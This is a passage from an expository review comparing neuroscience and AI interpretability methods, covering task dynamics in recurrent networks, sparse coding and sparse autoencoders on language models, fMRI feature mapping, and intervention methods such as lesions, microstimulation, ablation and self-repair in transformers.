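Whether units or motifs make better components depends on the units' activation function. When activations could not be negative, each motif tended to use its own cluster of units, and ablating a cluster impaired the tasks that needed its motif but left other tasks largely unaffected. With tanh units, whose activations can be negative, the units took part in many motifs and no such clusters stood out. Driscoll and her co-authors also found that a network could learn a new task quickly by rearranging motifs it already had.

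### One task, different dynamics

Motifs would be especially useful if every network that solved a task used the same ones. The 2019 comparison of recurrent networks found that their geometry depended on their architecture, but the arrangement of their fixed points was often the same. Qian and Pehlevan found even closer agreement when they trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, with different random starts and initial weights of different sizes. The networks consistently learned the standard solution, which for the choice between two streams of evidence was a line attractor for each context.

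Qian and Pehlevan suspected that this agreement reflected the way people train networks rather than what the tasks require. So they trained further networks with a penalty for resembling a standard one. The penalty measured how well a linear regression could predict the standard network's activity from the new network's, which would be easy if the new network contained a copy of the standard solution. Penalising RSA or CKA scores wouldn't have worked, because a network can bring these close to zero by keeping the standard solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity. They left activity that drives the output out of the penalty, since two networks that give the same answers have to share it.

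The new networks solved the tasks with activity that kept oscillating instead of resting on a line, a ring or the corners of a cube, and they stored information in the changing pattern. In the memory task, the direction that best encoded the angle rotated during the delay, so a decoder trained at one moment would often fail at another. In the task with two contexts, a linear decoder could easily read the context from the standard networks, but reaching similar accuracy on one of the new networks required a nonlinear decoder.

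These solutions usually performed less well than the standard one under the conditions used in training. But one did better than the standard networks at choosing between streams of very noisy evidence, and another did better at remembering an angle when both the noise and the delay were large. However, each task had only two new networks, and ordinary training didn't produce them.

It isn't clear which kind of solution brains use. In the task with two contexts, the standard networks resemble recordings more closely because they keep each variable in a stable direction. But Marino Pagan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a large set of networks trained on such a task covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with recordings from rats. In memory tasks, the standard networks hold activity constant during the delay, while in many recordings it keeps changing. Qian and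 Pehlevan also cite recent work that found signs of rotating activity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. If 40 trained networks use the same mechanism, that is good evidence that training tends to produce it, but much weaker evidence that an animal performing the same task uses it.

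## Finding more features than there are units

Sparse coding, like sparse component analysis, assumes that most components are inactive at any moment, but it can find more components than there are measurements. Bruno Olshausen and David Field brought it to wide attention in 1996 with a study of why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges. They cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and had a program learn a dictionary of patterns, so that it could rebuild each patch as a weighted sum of patterns with most weights near zero. A common form of the objective, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give in *From superposition to sparse codes*, is to minimise

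$$\sum_i \Big( \lVert y_i - \Theta z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_1 \Big)$$

Here $y_i$ holds the pixels of patch $i$, $z_i$ holds the weights, and the columns of $\Theta$ are the patterns, each of length 1. The second term adds up the weights' absolute values. The program alternates between finding the best weights for the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to suit those weights.

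Most of the learned patterns were short bars and edges, each with its own place, angle and width, much like the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had mapped. The program had no information about neurons, so the match suggested that the visual cortex is adapted to the sparse structure of natural scenes. But independent component analysis (ICA) soon produced similar patterns, so the match didn't prove that the cortex uses sparse coding.

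### Three features in two units

Sparse coding suits artificial networks if they use superposition, giving overlapping directions to more features than they have units. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_A = (1, 0), \qquad d_B = \big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad d_C = \big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

The activity pattern is the sum of the active features' directions. We read out a feature by taking the dot product of the pattern with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

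| Active features | Activity of the two units | Dot products for A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The threshold recovers a single active feature perfectly. With two active features, it still picks out the right ones but at half their strength, and with three, they cancel out completely. These errors matter little if the features are rarely active. If each is active independently on 1% of inputs, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature will have more than one. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that small networks trained to compress and rebuild sparse features learn arrangements like this one. When the features were active most of the time, the networks represented only as many features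 as they had units.

Klindt and colleagues looked for the same kind of addition in a large image network. They gave it pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and the sum of the first two activity patterns was close to the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat, and both together gave a similar result. Across ten further examples, the match was statistically significant for the network's activity but not for the pixels. But addition alone can't fully explain how the network represents images, because a plain sum would give the same pattern to a blue triangle with a red square and a red triangle with a blue square, which contain the same four properties.

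### When the features can be recovered

A better readout avoids the halved strengths by searching for the non-negative strengths with the smallest sum that reproduce the activity pattern. Because the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the pattern. For A and B together, the candidates therefore include (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), and the one with the smallest sum, (1, 1, 0), is correct. The search works for any input with at most two active features. If all three are active, with strengths (2, 1, 1), it wrongly returns (1, 0, 0).

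Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, supplies the general condition. If $N$ features share $M$ units and at most $K$ are active at once, a search like this can recover them with high probability when

$$M > C\,K \log\frac{N}{K}$$

for some constant $C$. With $C = 1$ and natural logarithms, a million features with 50 active at once need about 495 units. Doubling the number of features raises this only to about 530, but doubling the number active at once raises it to about 920. Superposition can therefore hold an enormous number of features if few of them are active together.

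*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) makes this condition the second of three steps in a theory of interpretable features. The first step is a claim that the network's activity is a linear function of the true features, and the third is a test of whether people can interpret what the search recovers. The linearity claim rests on a proof for networks trained to classify, which assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that there are as many units as features. Superposition violates the second assumption, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof doesn't cover the networks to which people want to apply the theory.

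Compressed sensing also assumes that the directions are known. In practice researchers have to learn them from the activity, which sometimes isn't enough to determine them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstructing the activity accurately isn't enough to separate two features that always occur together. If A and B always have the same strength $z$, together they contribute $z(d_A + d_B)$ to the network's activity, which a single feature explains equally well.

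### How a sparse autoencoder works

Running a separate search for every token in a large body of text is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with one layer of units, the encoder, which computes all the strengths at once. A second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

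$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the network under study, such as the residual stream at one token, and $f$ holds the strengths of the features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both layers to reduce $L$ over many tokens.

The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary holds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small. The researcher also chooses $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

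The penalty also makes every strength come out too low. If only one feature is active and its true strength is $a$, the best value of $f$ minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each token, but they use the same $k$ for every token, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of tokens instead, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so the first features have to give a rough reconstruction on their own and later ones add detail.

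Even a perfectly trained SAE can't always match the search. In the two-unit example, the encoder's sum for feature A is $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activity pattern. This sum must equal 1 for A alone, for A with B, and for A with C, so $w \cdot d_B$ and $w \cdot d_C$ must both be zero. Since $d_A = -d_B - d_C$, $w \cdot d_A$ is also zero, and $b$ must be 1. The encoder then outputs 1 for A even when only B is active. Klindt and colleagues cite a general proof that SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery, and report that a more powerful encoder helps.

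### Labelling the features

To label a feature, researchers usually collect text that activates it and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then test whether another language model can use the description to predict where the feature will activate in new text.

A feature can score well on this test and still fail to activate on text where it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model examples of text that activated a feature, asked it for similar text, and measured how often the feature activated on the results. They studied an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges couldn't tell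 79% of the missed texts from the original examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so the failures were rarely due to poor generated text. Tian and colleagues had to leave out most of the SAE's features, including the rarest ones, so the overall rate of these failures is unknown.

Anyone who searches thousands of features for one related to a topic will also find some that match it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled for this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features with the same correlations among themselves but no link of their own to the label. A feature passes only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a sufficient margin. Of the 512 most active features at one layer of a very small language model, 129 passed when the label was the sentiment of film reviews. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise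 or spurious correlations, but a real feature could fail because it represents something unrelated to sentiment, such as dates. The 10% limit on false discoveries also depends on the activations being roughly Gaussian, whereas sparse autoencoder features are zero most of the time.

### Results on language models

Researchers applied sparse coding to language long before SAEs became popular. In 2012 Murphy and colleagues compared sparse word vectors with ordinary dense ones by asking people to pick out the word that didn't belong in a list, such as "elephant" in "one, two, three, elephant". Klindt and colleagues report that people succeeded 92% of the time when the lists came from sparse vectors and 46% when they came from dense ones.

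Two groups, led by Hoagy Cunningham and Trenton Bricken, applied SAEs to small language models in 2023. Bricken's team at Anthropic studied a transformer with one layer of 512 MLP units and extracted thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as text. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the units. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs were working on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. That year, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activated on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

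These results made SAEs the leading answer to polysemantic units. Bricken and his co-authors had also suggested that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's "true features", and most later criticism is about that idea.

### Splitting, composition and absorption

Bricken's team had already seen their base64 feature split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. If SAEs found the true features, a larger dictionary should add missing features and leave the others unchanged.

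Leask and colleagues studied this by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a feature's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding features above that threshold mostly made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Those features improved the reconstruction only when they replaced their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

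Some features in the larger SAE each resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1. A blue square activates both at strength 1, giving a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" feature points halfway between them and activates at strength $\sqrt2$, giving a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. In a TopK SAE, the combined feature takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

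Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that SAE features are incomplete and can be broken down further, and that there is no single correct dictionary size.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. An SAE with features for mathematics and for algebra can activate one fewer feature on algebra text by building the mathematics direction into the algebra feature. The mathematics feature then doesn't activate on algebra, although its strongest examples still all look mathematical. Someone who used it to find mathematical text would miss the algebra. This may partly explain why features in larger dictionaries activated less reliably in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested.

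### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can also learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

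Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Unstable features were also active less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction much more, as well as GPT-2's predictions when they put the reconstruction back into the model.

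The features that fail to reappear aren't necessarily noise. Suppose one SAE learns the three directions in the two-unit example and another learns the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Either set can rebuild any pattern in the plane, but the closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none count as a match. This is a version of the rotation problem that affects PCA. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for it in the real SAEs, where the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace. But the effective dimension of that subspace is around 60% of the whole space, so even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal.

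Stability also depends on how many features are active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.87, so researchers may not always need to train many SAEs to find the stable ones.

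Researchers can also try to make training more consistent. Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to typical examples from the data. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes another method, which made dictionaries from different runs more similar. It also argues that archetypal SAEs appeared stable because the runs shared their starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs and used the ones that reappeared most often to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

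Agreement between runs is still weak evidence that a feature is real, because the same error could appear in every run. For example, the sparsity penalty favors a "blue square" feature whatever the starting weights. Plausible labels aren't enough evidence either, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines.

### Simple probes, and the case for discovery

The most damaging results for SAEs came from practical tests in early 2025. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features and on raw activations for 113 datasets, including conditions with few examples, unbalanced classes or mislabelled data. The SAE features sometimes did better but gave no consistent advantage. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, a linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even for kinds of request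 absent from its training data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did as well on familiar kinds but distinctly worse on new ones. The team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards. In AxBench, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that the difference between two average activations detected concepts better than SAE features did.

It makes sense that a probe did better, because an SAE can't add information to the raw activations and is trained without the labels that a probe learns from. But these experiments were fair tests of whether SAEs divide activations in a way that suits later tasks. If an SAE had found a single clean feature for harmful requests, a classifier built on that feature should have worked well on new kinds of request.

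Defenders reply that SAEs can suggest concepts nobody was looking for, whereas a probe needs labels, so researchers can train one only for a concept they have already thought of. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes this argument. Leask and colleagues also think SAEs remain useful, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but it means no longer claiming that the dictionary lists the network's parts. It also makes stability more important, because a discovery that depends on the SAE's random starting values may reveal little about the network. A researcher who finds an unexpected feature can check whether it reappears in other runs, then label fresh examples and train an ordinary probe on them.

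### Sparse features in models of the mouse brain

Neuroscientists have since brought SAEs back to the study of the visual cortex. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) used POYO+, a transformer trained on data from 256 mice to decode what a mouse is seeing or doing from calcium imaging of its neurons. Near its output, POYO+ compresses its information into 64 numbers. The researchers inserted a TopK SAE there, which expanded the 64 numbers into 192 features and then reconstructed the numbers from those features.

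The SAE made the decoder slightly less accurate. Without it, POYO+ identified the direction of moving stripes about 45% of the time, and their flicker rate about as often. With it, both figures fell by about 5 percentage points. But the SAE features were more selective than the original 64 numbers. The median SAE feature responded to 40% of the 40 combinations of direction and flicker rate, compared with 90% for the original numbers.

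Freeman and colleagues then ablated the features for one direction of movement, and this mainly harmed decoding of that direction. They also ablated features associated with SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. A classifier's accuracy at identifying these cells fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while its accuracy for VIP cells, another inhibitory type, didn't change significantly. Some information about SST cells remained because several features responded to both types. Projecting out a probe's direction, as in amnesic probing, might have removed more of this information, and would be a stricter comparison than the original 64 numbers.

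All of these features belong to POYO+, so they show how a trained decoder organises the activity it receives from the cortex. The mouse's own later brain areas may organise it differently. *NLDisco*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, applies SAEs directly to neural recordings, without an intermediate model. But the recovery condition is harder to satisfy with recordings alone, because $M$ is the number of recorded neurons, which is usually a tiny fraction of those in the area, and because their firing is noisy.

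### Explaining fMRI with sparse features

*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features from six vision models with voxels in people's visual cortex. Each voxel was matched to the feature whose activity over thousands of photographs was most similar to its own. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average over voxels was about 0.24. Many features matched to specialised regions represented the kind of content those regions respond to, such as faces for a face-selective region.

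*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) did this for sentences and tested the predictions more thoroughly. Eight people in a high-field scanner heard 200 sentences, three times each. The researchers passed the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B, averaged each SAE feature over the tokens in a sentence, and used lasso regression to select features for each voxel. They refitted each voxel's regression with ridge and always included surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are according to the language model. If surprisal alone predicts a voxel's response as well as the full regression does, the voxel probably tracks difficulty more than content.

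An average of 18 features per voxel from a Matryoshka SAE predicted the voxels' responses about as well as the full residual stream did. Adding the features to surprisal did not significantly improve predictions for voxels that earlier work had linked to difficult sentences, but it improved them considerably for voxels linked to abstract meaning. A feature for scenery lowered the predicted response in 156 of the 160 abstract-meaning voxels, and one for emotions raised it in 144.

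Averaging a feature's activations over a sentence can make the feature misleading. One of the most frequently selected features activates only on the first token of a sentence. Averaged over $T$ tokens, an activation of $a$ becomes $a/T$, so the average is higher for sentences with fewer tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the average tracks whether they contain rare words that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

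Some voxels responded reliably to language but didn't fit either of the known patterns, difficulty or abstractness. Lepori and colleagues found that the same features, mainly those for people, pronouns and emotions, predicted a group of 32 of these voxels. They then used ten of the features to search 1,490 other voxels for the same profile. In five of the eight people, 143 of the 178 voxels with that profile (80%) were in an area at the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes that is associated with thinking about other people's minds. Only 23% of the voxels that the features predicted well but with a different profile were there. The search used no anatomical information, so this is good evidence that the group is real. However, the profile didn't appear clearly in the other three people, and the researchers didn't run a separate test to locate the area in each person.

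Defenders of SAEs have this kind of discovery in mind. Lepori and colleagues say that doubts about whether SAE features have causal roles in language models don't affect their work, since they need only an interpretable set of predictors. Instability could still affect it, because the main analyses used one dictionary and a different training run might have led to different labels. The agreement across people is impressive, but everyone heard the same sentences.

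Lepori and colleagues also found that models of the brain's language areas relied heavily on the first 128 features of the Matryoshka SAE, which are its most general and make up 0.4% of the dictionary. They take this as a sign that the brain and the language model share their broadest distinctions but not finer ones. But each voxel averages over so many neurons that fMRI could miss fine distinctions even if single neurons encode them.

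## Intervening to test what a component does

A feature can predict a voxel's activity or help rebuild a language model's activations without affecting the system's behaviour. To learn whether a component affects that behaviour, researchers have to change the component and see what happens.

An intervention may show that a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it, or sufficient, meaning that inducing its activity produces the behaviour when nothing else in the system is altered. Neither result reveals the component's role, which is the operation it performs. Disabling one transistor in a microprocessor can stop a video game from loading, but that doesn't show that the transistor's function is to run that game.

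### The tools and their controls

Most ways of changing a brain have a counterpart in artificial networks, where the researcher can make the change exactly and undo it by running the network again.

| Method | What changes | How precisely | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Tissue dies permanently | Rarely follows an area's borders | Sham surgery, inspection of the damage, tests at several later times |
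| Network: ablation | A component's activation becomes zero, its average, or its value on unrelated input | Exact | Ablating random components, trying several replacement values |
| Drug silencing | Neurons near the injection stop firing for hours | From a fraction of a millimetre to a few millimetres | Injecting saline, injecting the drug nearby |
| Optogenetic silencing | Light stops neurons directly, or drives inhibitory neurons that stop their neighbours | One cell type, for milliseconds to seconds | The same light in animals without the light-sensitive protein |
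| Network: temporary ablation | The same as ablation, but only at chosen tokens or steps | Exact | The same ablation at other tokens or steps |
| Microstimulation | Current makes neurons near an electrode fire | An unknown mixture of cells and passing fibres, timed to the millisecond | Stimulating other sites, and at other times |
| Network: steering | Activations move along a chosen direction | Exact, at any strength | Random directions of the same length, checks on unrelated outputs |
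| Reactivation of tagged cells | Cells that were active during an earlier event fire again | Roughly the right cells, without their original rates or timing | Tagging cells during a different event |
| Network: activation patching | A component takes its value from another input | Exact | Patching other components, using inputs that differ in one property |

The last pair of methods, reactivating neurons with light and patching activations in a model, is the least evenly matched. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues gave a light-sensitive protein to cells in the hippocampus that were active while mice received shocks in one box. When light later made those cells fire in a different box, the mice froze. But the light couldn't reproduce the cells' original firing and didn't silence cells that had been quiet during the shocks, whereas a patch can restore every value in a model, including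 the zeros.

Researchers often compare ablation to a lesion. But a brain has days to adjust after a lesion, while an ablated network's remaining weights stay the same unless someone trains it further, so in this respect ablation is closer to sudden silencing.

### Stimulating face-selective sites

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) tested whether the activity of face cells affects what a monkey reports seeing. Two macaques saw a picture for 54 milliseconds, often with heavy visual noise, and then looked at one of two targets to report whether the picture showed a face. On some trials, the researchers passed a weak current through an electrode in the inferior temporal cortex for 50 milliseconds.

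Before applying the current, the researchers recorded the responses at each site. They called a site face-selective if its average response to faces exceeded its average response to other pictures by more than one standard deviation. The current made the monkey significantly more likely to answer "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, but at only one of the 55 other sites, which had just missed the cutoff. It did not make the monkey significantly less likely to answer "face" at any site.

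To measure the size of each shift, they fitted the probability of a "face" answer. For a single time of stimulation, the formula is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta x + \lambda I)}}$$

Here $x$ is the visual signal, which runs from −100 for a clear picture of something else to 100 for a clear face, and $I$ is 1 with the current on and 0 with it off. The current has the same effect as adding $\lambda/\beta$ to $x$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0, $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, turning on the current is equivalent to adding 10 to $x$, which raises the chance of a "face" answer on pure noise from 50% to 62%.

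The timing provided another control. When the current came in the first 50 milliseconds after the picture appeared, before visual signals normally reach this area, its effect was not significantly related to the site's selectivity. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, stimulating more selective sites produced larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.64. If the monkeys had learned to answer "face" whenever they felt a current, the effect wouldn't have depended on selectivity and timing in this way.

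Activity at these sites was enough to bias the decision, but this doesn't show that their role is to detect faces. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) found that stimulating face-selective patches distorted how monkeys perceived faces and also affected how they perceived some other objects with face-like shapes, such as apples. Cells that respond to certain shapes, whether or not the shapes belong to a face, could produce both results.

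Steering is a similar intervention on a language model. A researcher adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$ with strength $\alpha$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, and reads what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but it doesn't show what the direction does at ordinary strengths. Microstimulation has the same weakness, because the current makes many neurons fire together in a way they normally wouldn't.

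### Skills that survive a lesion but not sudden silencing

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that silencing a brain area can disrupt skills that an animal can perform without it. A deficit after silencing therefore doesn't prove that the area is necessary for the skill.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after losing the motor cortex. Yet five trained rats performed far worse when the researchers injected their motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Saline injections served as the control. In one rat, the lowest dose of muscimol severely disrupted the movements, but the same rat performed normally ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex. Briefly stimulating the motor cortex with light also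 disrupted the skill, although the same light didn't make a resting rat move.

In zebra finches, a small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. When researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, adult birds produced disordered sounds like those of young birds learning to sing. The same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug wasn't just leaking into HVC. Birds with permanent damage to Nif sang normally when they first sang again, two days after surgery.

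To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's resting activity dropped at once, then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly distorted. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing was returning to its old pattern.

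The rats and the birds with damage on both sides recovered their own individual movements and songs without practice in between, so they probably didn't relearn them. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons adjust their excitability to compensate for the lost input. Suppose each neuron in a chain needs an input of 10 to fire, and receives 8 from the previous neuron and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 8, so the chain stops. If the neurons then become more excitable and need only 7, the chain can run without Nif. The researchers' simulations behaved much like this. The real songs also became slower and ended early before they recovered, as the simulations predicted, though other mechanisms could have contributed.

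Otchy and colleagues call an input permissive if a behaviour needs it at that moment but the input supplies no essential information. An instructive input supplies information or a computation that the system can't get elsewhere. Silencing an input doesn't by itself show which kind it is. Silencing one area can also change activity in distant areas very quickly. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that when muscimol silenced the motor cortex of monkeys, premotor neurons in both hemispheres changed their activity as soon as the animals' grasping became impaired.

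Lesions can mislead in the opposite direction, because a skill can survive the loss of an area that contributed to it if another area can do the same job. *Methods matter* gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger eye movements. Animals soon recover from losing either one, but losing both causes lasting deficits.

The problem seen in the bird experiments could also arise in artificial networks. Ablating a unit might disrupt a later component that needs only its usual level of input. The network doesn't slowly adjust afterward, so researchers might not discover that it could do the task without the unit. Training the network further after the ablation would make the experiment more like a lesion, but the network could then relearn the task in another way.

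### Silencing one side of the brain or both

A set of interventions can show how components depend on each other. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, the activity of neurons in its premotor cortex predicts the movement. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* reviews earlier experiments which found that inhibiting one side of the premotor cortex during the wait makes the mouse more likely to move to that side.

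In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence large parts of the premotor cortex and recorded what happened next. Models that hold information through feedback usually recover badly from such a disturbance. In a line attractor, for example, a disturbance along the line permanently changes the stored value.

After the researchers silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern that drives the planned movement. When they silenced both, the difference between the activity for the two movements didn't return. They also cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could then maintain its preparatory activity on its own.

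Hu and colleagues explain that the activity might have depended on one hemisphere alone, on both hemispheres working together, or on a separate copy of the plan in each. Neither hemisphere could have maintained the activity after the cut if they had needed each other, and nothing could have restored the plan if it had existed only on the silenced side. Together, the results fit two copies that can correct each other, which is a much more specific conclusion than that the premotor cortex is necessary for planning.

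These results don't establish that the premotor cortex stores the plan alone. *Light Up the Brain* describes another experiment in which silencing the thalamus nearly stopped premotor spiking during the wait, and silencing the premotor cortex greatly reduced spiking in the thalamus. Silencing either area also impaired the task. The plan may therefore depend on a loop between the two areas, and silencing only one area can't show what that area contributes.

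### Compensation in transformers

Language models can also compensate for a lost component within a single pass. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation, which they call self-repair, for attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the correct next token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. If nothing later in the model reacted, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

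Researchers tested several model families on ordinary text, replacing each attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a head sometimes even improved the prediction.

Part of this happens without any reaction from later heads or units. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's size. Ablation tends to shrink the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains becomes larger. If $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the change in the logit is

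$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might explain 30% of self-repair. They also found small sets of MLP units that normally erase part of a head's output and so erase less when that output is missing.

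*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly backup heads can distort an ablation test. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", whose logit is 2.57 higher than that of "John". Three heads help to write the correct name to the output. Ablating all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups too causes 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

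To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating the three main heads. Ablating a backup has a larger effect in the second test. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that tested only the intact model.

This may sound as if the backups switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that many compensating components already oppose the main component in the intact model. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true, and found that one or two units in each carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then moved those main units through a range of values and measured the contribution of later components.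 For each later component, they fitted

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 with the main units at their normal values, 0 with them halfway between their values for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 with them at the opposite version's values. Suppose a later component has an own value of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of −1. In the intact model it contributes −0.5, so it opposes the verdict. When $\lambda$ falls to 0, it contributes 0.5 and supports the verdict. A researcher who compared only these two states might think that it had switched roles, although its contribution had followed one straight line.

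Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at intermediate values of $\lambda$ that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit. This is good evidence that these components do not switch suddenly. But they selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may differ among other components.

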